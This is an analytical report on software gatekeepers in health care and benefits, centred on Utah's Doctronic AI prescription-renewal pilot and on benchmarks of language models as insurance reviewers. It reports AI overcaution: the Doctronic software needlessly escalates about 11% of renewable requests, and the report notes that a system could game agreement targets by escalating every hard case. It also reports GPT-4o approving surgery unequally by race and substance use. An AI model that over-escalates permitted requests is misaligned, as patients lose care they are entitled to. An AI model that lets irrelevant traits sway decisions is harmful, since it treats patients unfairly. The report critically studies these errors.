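A patient whose prescription has run out of refills needs a doctor to renew it. In January 2026, Utah began letting software from the company Doctronic do this for about 190 common medicines, excluding controlled substances and injectables. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the software to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug or change a dose.

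Patients prove their identity online and photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the renewal fits clinical guidelines, the software sends the prescription to a pharmacy. If the database lists a different dose, or the answers raise a concern, it passes the case to a physician. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician at any time.

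This resembles an approve-or-escalate design, in which software may approve a request alone but must pass every other case to a person. But if the software can't confirm the patient's identity or read the label, it tells the patient that it can't help and gives a technical support address, which amounts to a procedural denial that no clinician sees. Drug Topics' *Utah Launches Pilot Program for AI Chatbot to Renew Prescriptions* (2026) points out that the need for online access and photographs may exclude some people.

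In the agreement's first phase, physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, they check every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it reaches the pharmacy. In the third, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes a 10% sample in the second phase, which would make rare errors much harder to find.

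### Both kinds of error in the first results

The state published results for the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. For 1,000 requests, the published percentages give the following counts.

| Software's decision | Physicians' judgment | Requests |
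|---|---|---|
| Renew | First reviewer agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First reviewer wanted more information, second agreed | 43 |
| Renew | Neither reviewer agreed | 22 |
| Pass to a physician | Appropriate | 193 |
| Pass to a physician | Overly cautious | 87 |

By this count the software wrongly recommended 22 renewals and needlessly escalated 87 requests. Those 87 were about 11% of the 785 requests, out of 1,000, that the physicians would have renewed. A physician can still renew an escalated prescription, so these aren't false denials, but the patient may have to wait.

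The count of 22 wrongly recommended renewals is probably too low. A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, and so could overrule the first physician's objections but could not object to any of the 655 renewals the first had accepted. By the first physician's judgment alone, the software wrongly recommended 65 renewals. The inspector general's three-physician panel for Medicare denials was biased toward the gatekeeper in the same way.

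Physicians often disagree with each other, however, so even an excellent system could not agree with all of them. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other.

The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each case on the information the software had collected. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the physician might approve the renewal as the software did, because the problem was not in the record. Utah has since started an independent evaluation, and the American College of Physicians wants independent evidence of safety before the state allows renewals without a physician's review.

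The state is stricter with its second pilot, in which the company Legion renews psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce requires physicians to agree with the software in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's software would fail the first test with an agreement rate of either 91% or 97%. But if the Legion rule counts only renewals, software could pass by escalating every difficult case, so the state would need a separate limit on unnecessary escalations.

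Nobody had reported a serious safety incident in the Doctronic pilot after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. This is weak evidence about rare harms, because with 250 patients and no incidents, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%.

### How cautious the software should be

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. The state, however, described overcaution in a new system as "appropriate and welcome" in its data sheet, TechTarget reported.

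The choice depends on how many wrong renewals the company would accept for each needless escalation it avoids. Suppose a looser setting approved 40 of the 87 requests that the software escalated needlessly, along with 10 of the 193 that it was right to escalate. That would be worthwhile only if a wrong renewal were less than four times as bad as a needless escalation. This might be true for an allergy pill, but it almost certainly isn't for a blood thinner, where a wrong renewal could lead to a fatal bleed and a needless escalation might mean a day's wait.

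In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Alan Smith, a family physician who heads the state's medical licensing board, gave the example of blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription. The board learned of the pilot only after it began and asked the state to suspend it.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) replies that missed medicine is also dangerous, citing an estimate that links it to about 125,000 US deaths a year. The pilot could prevent only a small fraction of these deaths, since people also miss medicine because they forget it, can't afford it or dislike its effects.

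The memo's comparison with current practice is more persuasive. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, based on the pharmacy's own records. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients whose earlier records they usually can't see. But the memo acknowledges that missing information matters most in long-term illness, and that a pharmacist may know the patient.

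Critics wanted Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record first. According to the memo, requiring either the record or a free video visit with a clinician would exclude some of the people with the most to gain from the pilot. One survey found that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office recommended that Doctronic offer both options and record why patients decline them.

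The memo proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs. Doctronic would drop flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding, recent procedures and interacting drugs before every refill, and any worrying answer would go to a physician. They would also start with a 30-day supply and see a physician after about 90 days. These rules would in effect set a different approval threshold for each type of drug, in line with the cost formula.

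By October 2026 Utah had also approved pilots by Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The Doctronic agreement requires monthly counts of accepted and denied requests, and of how often physicians agreed with each type of decision. If Utah publishes those counts for every company, along with the number of patients that the identity and label checks turned away, researchers could compare false approvals and false denials across systems.

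## What happens to people after a denial or an unneeded approval

Utah's monthly counts could show how often its renewal software makes each kind of mistake. The cost ratio also depends on how much harm each mistake does. This is harder to measure because nobody can see how a refused patient would have fared with an approval. In surveys, patients and doctors give their own judgment of what would have happened. Cohort studies compare refused patients with others, who may have been healthier or sicker from the start. The most reliable estimates come from cases where chance, or something close to it, decided who got help.

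### What patients and doctors report

The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* reports on 4,589 privately insured adults under 65, interviewed between July and October 2025. In the year before the interview, 21% had been refused coverage for care that a doctor recommended for them or a family member. About 13% reported a prior authorization denial and 8% a denied claim.

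| Reported result of the denial | Prior authorization denials | Claim denials |
|---|---|---|
| Care was delayed | 41% | 30% |
| A health problem got worse | 28% | About 20% |
| The household spent more | About 30% | Nearly 70% |

Roughly 600 people in the sample had a prior authorization denial, so the 28% represents about 170 of them. Respondents judged for themselves whether the denial made their health worse. The survey also counts any refusal of care that a doctor recommended, whether or not the request met the insurer's rules, so it mixes false denials with correct ones.

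The margin of error for privately insured adults is 1.7 percentage points, according to Medical Economics, but that covers only sampling error. About 14% of people contacted by address and 1.5% of those contacted on prepaid phones responded, though most interviews came from a standing panel. The Fund also takes a position on the issue, recommending stricter rules for insurers in its report.

About half of the people who reported a denial in the survey said they had challenged it, compared with 11.5% of denials in Medicare Advantage. Differences in insurance may explain some of the gap, but people may also be more likely to remember denials they challenged. If so, the survey misses many minor denials, and the percentages reporting harm are too high for denials as a whole.

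In a July 2025 poll of 1,283 adults, KFF (2025) found that 22% of insured adults had been denied coverage within two years. In a January poll of 1,426 adults, KFF (2026) found that 33% had. The increase may come mostly from the wording of the question, because the July figure covers only people who said they had needed prior authorization, while the January figure appears to cover any refusal. KFF also acknowledged in July that insurers record fewer delays and denials than patients report. In the January poll, a quarter of those with a denial or delay reported a "major negative impact" on their physical health, and a third reported one on their finances.

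The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,000 physicians in December 2025, and 26% reported that prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event such as a hospitalization, permanent damage or a death. The question, published in AMA (2026), asked whether this had "ever" happened to a patient in the doctor's care. The result is therefore a share of doctors over their whole careers, and we can infer little from it about the risk to each patient.

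The physicians averaged 40 requests a week. As a rough estimate, suppose each made that many for 50 weeks a year over ten years, or 20,000 requests in all. If serious events struck at random, a risk of about 1 in 66,000 requests would mean that 26% of doctors had seen at least one. The true risk could be much higher, because doctors don't hear about every bad outcome and some may have seen many. It could also be lower, because a doctor whose request was refused isn't a neutral judge of what caused the harm.

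The AMA campaigns to reduce prior authorization, and its survey questions don't cover whether the process ever stopped a treatment that would have hurt a patient. For the previous edition, the AMA drew its sample from a commercial panel and kept only physicians who handle these requests in a typical week. The share in that edition was 29%. The three-point drop since then is probably noise, because the share of doctors who have "ever" seen something shouldn't fall much in a year.

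### Comparing refused patients with approved ones

Cancer is the obvious place to look for harm because treatment is urgent and hospitals keep good records. *Insurance Denials and Patient Treatment in a Large Academic Radiation Oncology Center* (Shin, Chino and colleagues, 2024) followed 206 radiotherapy cases that insurers had denied at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer hospital. Insurers eventually approved 62% without changes and another 27% after changes to the technique or dose. The other 11% still had no approval when treatment was due to start, and the hospital treated most of those patients anyway.

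Treatment started late in 72 cases, by a median of five days. In 21 cases the insurer required a different dose, and the median biologically effective dose, a measure that accounts for how a course is divided into sessions, fell from 60 to 37.5 units. A lower dose can make a tumor more likely to grow back. Of the 141 patients whose cancer had spread, 78 died, but the study had no comparison group of approved patients, so we can't tell whether the refusals caused any of these deaths.

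Many of these refusals may also have been correct. By the hospital's own count, 75 of the 206 requests fell outside national treatment guidelines, including 51 of the 64 for patients with widespread disease. The hospital has a billing department that can contest denials, and it can afford to treat some patients without approval, so patients at a small clinic may fare worse.

*The Patient Experience of Prior Authorization for Cancer Care* (Chino, Baez and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 178 patients. Most of the delays they reported lasted at least two weeks.

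Even a short delay might be dangerous. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Researchers Find Measurable Patient Harm Linked to Prior Authorization* (2025) describes a review in which delays of one to three weeks were associated with worse cancer control and lower survival. *Correction* (Khorana, Tullio and colleagues, 2019), a notice amending their study of US cancer records, reports that patients with early lung or pancreatic cancer who waited more than six weeks had substantially lower five-year survival.

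Patients who wait for treatment differ from those who don't in ways that also affect survival, which is called confounding. Some wait because they have heart disease that doctors must treat first, or because they live far from a hospital, and both would shorten their lives even without the delay. The bias can also run the other way, because doctors rush the sickest patients into treatment, which makes quick treatment look deadly. *Impact of diagnosis-to-treatment interval on mortality in patients with early-stage breast cancer*, a study of Korean insurance records, lists what its data lacked, including the reason for each delay, the tumor's grade, and the patient's education. Khorana and colleagues mention that uninsured Americans, who don't go through prior authorization, started treatment sooner for some cancers, but this doesn't show that being uninsured is good for cancer patients.

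Direct comparisons of refused and approved cancer patients are rare. One from outside insurance is *Comparative survival of cancer patients requiring Israeli permits*, which followed 3,816 patients from Gaza who applied to leave for chemotherapy or radiotherapy between 2008 and 2017. In 2015–2017, patients whose first application failed died at 1.45 times the rate of those whose first application succeeded (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.78). In 2008–2014 the ratio was 0.84, a difference that could have been due to chance.

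A failed permit application may have delayed patients longer in the later years, or the authorities may have refused a different kind of patient. The study adjusted for the differences it could measure but can't rule out others, and a permit refused for security reasons isn't much like a refused scan. Still, insurers' records could provide this kind of comparison, and so far they have not.

### Strict judges and lenient judges

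The best evidence on denials comes from US disability insurance. An examiner makes the first decision, and a refused applicant can ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. Hearing offices assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges approve far more applicants than others.

Suppose two judges each decide 1,000 applications for benefits. One approves 700 and the other 500. Because the cases were assigned at random, the two groups of applicants should be alike in health, age and work history. Three years later, 248 of the lenient judge's applicants are in the labor force, compared with 300 of the strict judge's. The only systematic difference between the groups is that the lenient judge approved 200 more people, so those 200 must account for the gap of 52. Benefits reduced their labor force participation by 52 / 200, or 26 percentage points.

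*The Effect of Disability Insurance Receipt on Labor Supply* (French and Song, 2012) found an effect of that size among real applicants. *Disability and Distress* (Deshpande, Gross and Su, 2019) reports effects of around 30 points in similar studies of examiners and judges.

Besides random assignment, the method requires that a judge's strictness affect applicants' later lives only through the decision, and that the lenient judge approve everyone the strict judge would have approved. If the lenient judge were more generous about back pain but harsher about depression, the extra 200 approvals would be the net result of some people gaining approval and others losing it.

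The estimate describes only those 200 people. Both judges would have approved the 500 strongest cases and refused the 300 weakest, so the comparison gives no information about those cases. This matters for false denials because a gatekeeper that overlooks a document in the file can refuse someone with a very strong case, who may have much more to lose than a borderline applicant.

Who counts as borderline also changes over time. Hoynes, Maestas and Strand (2024) found an effect on earnings 12% to 15% smaller than French and Song had found for the 1990s. The program had since become stricter, so the people on the borderline were less able to work.

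For most borderline applicants, a denial means less money. Suppose 100 of them would each have received $18,000 a year, about the average for a new beneficiary. If denial leads 26 more of them to work, those 26 would have to earn about $69,000 a year each to replace the group's lost benefits. French and Song found that more than 60% of applicants refused by a judge later got benefits, so many of the refused applicants in these studies lost only a few years of payments.

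*Disability Insurance Income Saves Lives* (Gelber, Moore and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which Black and colleagues used the assignment of judges to measure how disability benefits affect mortality. Benefits raised the death rate of borderline applicants and lowered it among sicker ones. One explanation is that work is good for people who can manage it, while those who can't work need the money and the health insurance that comes with the benefit. On this evidence, a denial might improve a borderline applicant's health but could be fatal for a very sick one.

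Gelber and colleagues studied the effect of the money separately, using the formula that sets each payment. In 2020 the program replaced 90% of a worker's past monthly earnings up to $960, and only 32% of the next portion. Workers just below and just above that line are otherwise alike, but payments rise more slowly with earnings above it. If money protects health, the relation between past earnings and death rates should change slope at the same point.

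It does bend there, and again at a second point in the formula that affects families. Among 3.6 million people who joined the program between 1997 and 2009, an extra $1,000 a year reduced lower-income beneficiaries' annual death rate by 0.18 to 0.35 percentage points, or 5% to 10%. Gelber and colleagues found no such effect for higher-income beneficiaries. They also found none for people who won benefits only at a hearing, which fits the results from judges.

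The effects of taking away people's benefits are mixed. *The impact of Disability Insurance reassessment on healthcare use*, a study of Australia, describes a Dutch reform after which death rates rose among women and fell among men. It also cites British research in which suicides increased more in areas with more reassessments, though that pattern could have other causes.

### Losing Medicaid

Under the Affordable Care Act, each state decided whether to extend Medicaid to more low-income adults, so researchers can compare similar people in states that did and didn't. Wyse and Meyer did this with records on 37 million people. They found that the expansions raised Medicaid enrollment by 12 percentage points and reduced deaths among low-income adults by 2.5%. If the whole reduction came from the 12% who newly enrolled, their risk of death fell by about 21% (2.5 / 12).

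NBER's *Medicaid’s Lifesaving Effects on Low-Income Adults* makes clear that this "if" is an assumption. If the new money also kept clinics open for everyone else, the effect per enrollee would be smaller. The estimate that the remaining states could have avoided 12,800 deaths is close to the 15,600 that the UC Davis Center for Poverty and Inequality Research reported from a separate analysis.

Losing coverage can affect people differently from gaining it, and a person who loses Medicaid over paperwork may get it back in months. The closest American example of a gatekeeper comes from Arkansas, which from June 2018 required many adults on Medicaid to report 80 hours a month of work or similar activity, at first only through a website. About 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped the policy in March 2019.

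In a 2019 study in *The New England Journal of Medicine*, Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed low-income adults in Arkansas and three other states. Among Arkansans aged 30 to 49, the first group covered by the state's Medicaid work requirement, the share without insurance rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. Employment didn't increase. More than 95% of the people subject to the requirement already met it or should have been exempt.

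If the same were true of the 18,000, about 17,000 of them would have lost coverage despite qualifying. The real number is probably lower, because people who weren't working had more reason not to report. These were procedural denials, and the state never checked who would have passed.

In a follow-up survey published in *Health Affairs* in 2020, Sommers and colleagues asked people who had lost Medicaid what happened next. 56% had delayed care and 64% had delayed taking medicine because of cost. Half had serious trouble paying medical debts. These are self-reports, and some would have had the same problems even if they had kept Medicaid.

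Neither survey could measure deaths. If 4 in 1,000 of these adults die in a normal year, and losing Medicaid undoes the 21% reduction in deaths that Wyse and Meyer found, there would be about 19 extra deaths a year among 18,000 people. No survey of a few thousand adults could detect a change that small, so the lack of evidence on deaths in Arkansas doesn't mean that nobody died.

### What an unneeded approval does

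False approvals also hurt people. In 2002, J. Bruce Moseley and colleagues published a trial in which 180 patients with knee arthritis had either arthroscopic surgery or a sham operation with only skin incisions. Over two years, the real surgery did no more for pain or movement than the sham. An insurer that approved the surgery for such a patient would have exposed them to the risks of an operation with no added benefit.

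An unneeded test can lead to further care and costs, even when the test itself is harmless. Ishani Ganguli and colleagues (2019) studied Medicare patients who had an electrocardiogram (ECG) before cataract surgery, which guidelines advise against for most of them. About 16% went on to have further tests, visits or treatments that the ECG may have prompted. This follow-up care cost Medicare an estimated $35 million a year, roughly ten times as much as the ECGs.

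In Shin and colleagues' radiotherapy cases, insurers refused some requests for focused radiation in patients whose breast cancer had spread to only a few places. A trial had already suggested that adding this treatment to standard care didn't help such patients live longer. The doctors had some reason to hope, because a smaller trial that mixed several kinds of cancer had found longer survival. But a denial would have spared the patients a treatment with no proven benefit for their cancer.

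Gatekeeping can also reduce waste without detectable harm. Medicare pays for non-emergency ambulance rides only when any other transport would endanger the patient, but some companies were taking people to dialysis three times a week when they could have gone by car. In December 2014, Medicare began requiring prior authorization for repeated rides in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina. An evaluation commissioned by CMS found that spending on these rides fell by about three quarters, with little or no sign of harm to patients' health or access to care. CMS later extended the requirement to the whole country.

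The ambulance rule had advantages that most gates lack. Many requests were improper, the criterion was fairly easy to check, and refused patients could often still get to dialysis in a van or a relative's car. Evaluators could look for harm in hospital and death records because everyone affected stayed in Medicare. Averages could still hide a few patients who missed treatment because they had no ride.

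For disability benefits, the main harm of a false approval is lost work. *The Impact of Disability Insurance on Beneficiaries’ Earnings* (Gelber, 2015) estimated that each extra dollar of benefits reduces earnings by 20 cents. But the later mortality study by Gelber and colleagues found a clear effect on earnings only for higher-income beneficiaries.

Benefits paid to people who don't qualify under the medical rules aren't all wasted, because some of these people may need help almost as badly as those who do qualify. Deshpande and Lockwood found in *Beyond Health* that recipients with milder conditions were much more likely than non-recipients to have had serious problems besides poor health. In *Disability Risk, Disability Insurance and Life Cycle Behavior*, Low and Pistaferri weighed the insurance the program provides against the work it discourages. They concluded that making the program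 less strict would increase overall welfare because it rejects so many disabled applicants.

### A rough cost ratio

Gelber and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the cost ratio for one kind of decision. To stay close to what they measured, the estimate uses a partial denial, in which the Social Security Administration wrongly pays a lower-income beneficiary $1,000 a year too little. The matching false approval is an extra $1,000 a year paid to someone who isn't entitled to it.

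Where payments are lowest, an extra $1,000 a year prevents 0.21 to 0.35 deaths a year per 100 beneficiaries, so preventing one death costs $286,000 to $476,000. Gelber and colleagues estimate the cost at $36,000 to $59,000 per year of life saved, which implies about eight more years of life for each death prevented. When they include families, the range is $36,000 to $65,000. They note that a year of life is typically valued at $50,000 to $150,000, so a dollar of benefits buys between $0.77 (50 / 65) and $4.17 (150 / 36) worth of longer life.

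To get from there to a ratio, assume that:

- the dollar is also worth a dollar to the beneficiary for ordinary spending, on top of the longer life;
- a dollar saved by the wrongful underpayment is worth a dollar to taxpayers;
- a dollar paid to someone who isn't entitled to it is completely wasted, and does nothing else.

The first two assumptions cancel out, so wrongly withholding a dollar costs $0.77 to $4.17, while wrongly paying one costs $1. The cost ratio is therefore between 0.8 and 4.2. By the earlier formula, the approval threshold is 56% at the lower ratio and 19% at the higher one. All three assumptions are debatable, and changing them changes the ratio considerably.

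| Change to the assumptions | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Each tax dollar costs an extra 30 cents to raise, and each wrongly paid dollar reduces earnings by 20 cents | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| The benefit counts only for the longer life it buys | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| A wrongly paid dollar is still worth 50 cents to society | 1.5 | 8.3 |

The 30-cent and 50-cent figures are illustrative. The negative figure means that withholding the money would do more good than harm, which follows only if we give no weight to the food and rent it would have paid for. The ranges use the study's central estimates and leave out its sampling error, so the real uncertainty is wider.

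A larger problem is that the ratio depends on who is refused. For people who won their benefits at a hearing, Gelber and colleagues found no effect on deaths. Under the original assumptions, wrongly withholding a dollar from them would do society no net harm, because the taxpayers' gain would equal the beneficiary's loss. Few people would accept that, since a dollar matters more to someone too ill to work than to the average taxpayer. If a dollar matters twice as much to them, the ratio for these people is 1. For the lower-income beneficiaries in the main estimate, it rises to between 1.8 and 5.2.

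## Tests of language models as coverage reviewers

Using a cost ratio to choose a gatekeeper requires knowing how often each candidate makes false denials and false approvals. Researchers have begun testing language models on coverage decisions, but most of the tests report accuracy without separating the two kinds of mistake. Two of the tests include counts detailed enough to calculate separate rates.

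### Many rules, one decision

*InsClaimBench* (2026) tests language models on the whole decision on a claim, from single rules to the final payment. Its 3,780 claims cover cars, property and health. Claims experts helped turn policies and laws into simple true-or-false rules, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote claim files to fit them. Fixed formulas then gave the correct decision and payment for each claim. Four claims experts worked through about a tenth of the claims without seeing the answers.

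| | Right decision, all claims | Right decision, medical claims | Right decision and amount | Single rules judged correctly | Every rule in a claim correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80% | 74% | 70% | 95% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% | 70% | 73% | 95% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77% | 72% | 69% | 87% | 27% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 77% | 72% | 65% | 92% | 26% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80% | 70% | 64% | 89% | 15% |
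| Qwen3.5-27B | 74% | 65% | 48% | 91% | 15% |

The experts made the right decision on 97% of the claims they checked.

The last two columns show how small errors compound. A claim involves about 23 rules on average. If a model judges each rule correctly 95.5% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all 23 right in about 35% of claims, which is close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 37%. The experts judged 94% of individual rules correctly, no better than GPT-5.6 Sol, yet they reportedly got every rule right in 92% of claims. Both figures can be true only if the experts misjudged about 80% of the rules in the few claims where they made mistakes, so the 92% may not be comparable with the models' figures.

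A model can get a rule wrong and still reach the right decision. If the policy had lapsed, for example, the claim fails however the model judges the hospital's bill. The models also decided whether a claim should be paid in a separate request, without seeing their answers on the rules. In about half of all claims, GPT-5.6 Sol got at least one rule wrong and still reached the right decision.

Small errors can add up to many false denials when a system checks every rule and refuses a claim if any rule fails. Suppose a claim must meet ten conditions and the model judges each one independently with 95% accuracy. It gets all ten right for only 60% of valid claims, so it falsely denies the other 40%. To approve a claim that fails exactly one condition, the model has to misjudge that condition and get the other nine right, which happens 3% of the time. Misjudging an exception can also lead to a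 wrongful approval. In one *InsClaimBench* example, a waiting period blocks a claim unless an accident caused the illness, so a model that wrongly finds an accident will approve a claim it should refuse.

*InsClaimBench* doesn't report how many of the models' wrong decisions were false denials, or what share of its claims were payable. GPT-5.6 Sol decided about 169 of the 638 medical claims wrongly. If half of the claims were payable, its false denial rate could be anywhere from 0% to 53%. The researchers could calculate the actual rate from the answers they already have.

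A model can also correctly approve a claim but falsely deny part of it by calculating too low a payment. In a worked example, a patient submits a medical bill for 24,000 yuan. The policy excludes 2,000 and someone else has already paid 10,000, which leaves 12,000. The policy covers half of the first 10,000 of this and all of the rest, so the insurer owes 7,000. A model that applied the 50% rate to the full 12,000 would calculate only 6,000. GPT-5.6 Sol made the right decision but calculated the wrong amount in about one claim in ten.

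The test also includes variants of each claim that change the key facts behind one rule, as might happen when a patient appeals and supplies a missing document. Some of these changes should reverse an intermediate judgment, such as whether the policy covers the event. When a model had judged the original claim correctly, it still misjudged the changed one 29% to 40% of the time. The models saw each version separately, so their earlier answers could not have influenced the later ones. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a model would reliably correct a denial once the patient supplied the right evidence.

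Real reviewers also have to find the records, look up the policy, consult colleagues and write to the patient. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, which are models that operate software on their own, on simulated cases with 20 health care applications and a handbook of 1,290 documents. On the insurer's side, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 41% of attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 32% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 7%.

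These pass rates understate how often the agents made the right decision. An agent passes only if its final records satisfy a set of fixed checks and a language model approves its written work, so a correct refusal with a faulty letter can fail. SNAP's procedural error rate has the same problem. Chen and colleagues don't report separately how often agents refused valid requests and how often they approved invalid ones.

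Newer models have not clearly solved the reviewing tasks. In *When Agent Governance Helps* (2026), which adds procedures and advice to such agents, a model newer than Claude Opus 4.8 passed 9 of 25 tasks for the insurer and 18 of 25 for the doctor's office. With only 25 tasks, the margin of error on the first result is almost 20 percentage points.

### When the file doesn't settle the question

The claims in *InsClaimBench* contain enough evidence to decide every rule, but real requests often don't, and a gatekeeper then has to approve, refuse or ask for more evidence. Seo, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, tested how language models handle this under South Korea's rules for paying for cancer drugs. For each of 74 drug regimens for cervical, uterine and ovarian cancer, they wrote three cases: a patient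 who met every condition (eligible), one who clearly broke a condition (ineligible), and one with a required fact missing (undeterminable).

Three cancer specialists and a nurse who reviews insurance claims checked the 222 cases. The nurse and the specialists initially agreed on 95% of them and resolved the rest by discussion. The researchers then gave six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the official guideline and an explicit definition of "undeterminable." Each model judged each case three times, and the researchers took the majority answer.

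The models correctly classified 87% to 99% of the eligible and ineligible cases, but only 45% to 70% of the undeterminable ones. The published rates and error counts can be used to reconstruct how the combined mistakes of all six models were distributed.

| Correct answer | Models said eligible | Models said ineligible | Models said undeterminable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible (444 answers) | 432 | 0 to 12 | 0 to 12 |
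| Undeterminable (444) | 188 | 8 | 248 |
| Ineligible (444) | 8 to 20 | 417 | 7 to 19 |

The models wrongly refused at most 12 of 444 eligible cases (2.7%) and wrongly approved between 8 and 20 of the ineligible ones (2% to 5%). When a fact was missing, they approved 42% of cases and refused 2%, so nearly all of their mistakes on incomplete files were wrongful approvals.

The harm from approving incomplete requests depends on how many of the patients would qualify. Suppose 1,000 requests each lack a document and 800 of the patients would qualify. A model that approves 42% of these requests at random spares 336 qualifying patients a wait and approves 84 who don't qualify. These approvals do more good than harm if a false approval is less than four times as bad as the delay. In Korea, the national insurer reviews claims after the patient has had the drug, so a hospital that relied on a mistaken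 "eligible" could lose the price of the drug, typically about $2,200 to $4,400 for each treatment cycle.

The models made the most mistakes where the rules were most complicated. For uterine cancer, where some regimens have up to 11 conditions, they recognized only 17% of undeterminable cases. Many errors came from overlooking a heading that limited a regimen to one purpose, such as maintenance treatment, or a footnote that let only certain hospitals prescribe a drug. Telling the models to check each condition step by step made no significant difference. Converting the guideline from its original PDF into structured text lowered every model's accuracy, by more than 10 percentage points for the two Claude models. An insurer could therefore make a model noticeably less accurate by changing the format of the policy it reads.

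The test is easier than real reviewing in one way, because the models received the patient's details as a neat list rather than as doctors' notes. It may also be too strict, because Seo and colleagues scored the models against the written guideline, while the specialists found that the national insurer pays for some regimens in practice even when the patient doesn't strictly meet it.

### Identical tumors, different patients

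When a file is incomplete, facts that shouldn't matter can also have more influence on the decision. In *Disparities in AI‐Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, 19,900 times as a medical reviewer for an insurer with limited resources. The simulated patients all had the same tongue cancer and needed surgery to rebuild the tongue. They differed only in details such as age, sex, race, income, home zip code and substance use. The model had to approve either a free flap, which moves tissue and blood vessels from the forearm, or a cheaper skin graft.

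The model approved the flap in 73% of runs for a 30-year-old Asian man and in 30% of runs for a 30-year-old Black man. With 100 runs for each profile, the 43-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. The approval rate was 43% for a 55-year-old who didn't smoke, drink or use drugs, 18% for a smoker and 16% for a heavy drinker.

These figures aren't false denial rates, because Wu and colleagues wrote the file so that either operation would be reasonable, gave the model no coverage rule, and didn't let it refuse treatment altogether. If an insurer's rules had covered the flap for everyone with this cancer, the model would have falsely denied it to 27% of the Asian men and 70% of the Black men. If the rules had covered only the graft, the model's errors would have been false approvals, mostly for the Asian men.

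The racial pattern in the headline comparison also varied across sets of profiles. In another set, which gave a patient's socioeconomic status but not sex, the flap rate among high-status patients was 57% for Black patients, 40% for Asian patients and 24% for white patients. (The paper's text describes high-status Asian patients as the most likely to get the flap, which its table contradicts.) Irrelevant details seem to have strongly affected the model's decisions, but the direction of the effect depended on the rest of the profile. A test with only one set of profiles could miss the problem or get its direction wrong.

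Wu and colleagues then added details of the tumor, and the model chose the flap in 98% to 100% of runs whatever the patient's race or status. This is encouraging, but the new text also included the surgeon's preference for the flap and expectation that it would give better results, which practically gave the model the answer. The test doesn't show what the model would choose from a file with good clinical detail and no such recommendation.

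Adding the same details didn't close the gap for substance use. The model approved the flap for 90% of smokers, 77% of drinkers and 60% of people who used illicit drugs, compared with 100% of people who did none of these. Smoking can slow healing, so a reviewer might have a medical reason for caution, but the model cited poor healing as a reason to refuse the flap to some patients and to approve it for others.

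### Real requests and real appeals

The best evidence on real files comes from a company testing its own product. Anterior sells software that combines language models with fixed logic to review prior authorization requests. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane, 2026) compared the software's recommendations with the decisions of experienced nurses on 7,166 real requests under 27 coverage guidelines. The software recommends either approval or further review, never denial, and the nurses had the same two options.

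| | Nurse approved | Nurse escalated |
|---|---|---|
| Software approved | 2,901 | 230 |
| Software escalated | 203 | 3,832 |

If the nurses' decisions are treated as correct, the software escalated 203 of the 3,104 requests it should have approved (6.5%) and approved 230 of the 4,062 it should have escalated (5.7%).

Selvaraj and colleagues' main measure is an overall error rate, about 6%, that counts false approvals and needless escalations equally. But a false approval might mean paying for an unnecessary operation, while a needless escalation might take half an hour of a nurse's time and delay the patient by a day.

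Combining needless escalations and false approvals into one error rate weakens the fairness test that the measure was designed for. The error rate was 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men, and similarly close between age groups and between richer and poorer patients. But if all of the errors for women were needless escalations and all of the errors for men were false approvals, women would face many more delays even though the overall error rates would still be almost equal. The company has the data to compare the two kinds of error separately for each group, which would settle whether the groups are treated differently.

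The evidence on racial fairness is limited because the files recorded race for only 920 patients. With that sample, the test had about a 50% chance of detecting a true five-point difference.

The nurses' decisions are also an imperfect standard, because physicians can approve requests that nurses escalate. Medicare Advantage insurers refuse 7.7% of requests. If the refusal rate here was similar, physicians eventually approved about 86% of the escalated requests. Many of the software's 230 "false approvals" would then be requests that a physician would also have approved, so the software may make fewer false approvals than the test suggests. The test also ends before a physician refuses any request, so it gives no information about false denials.

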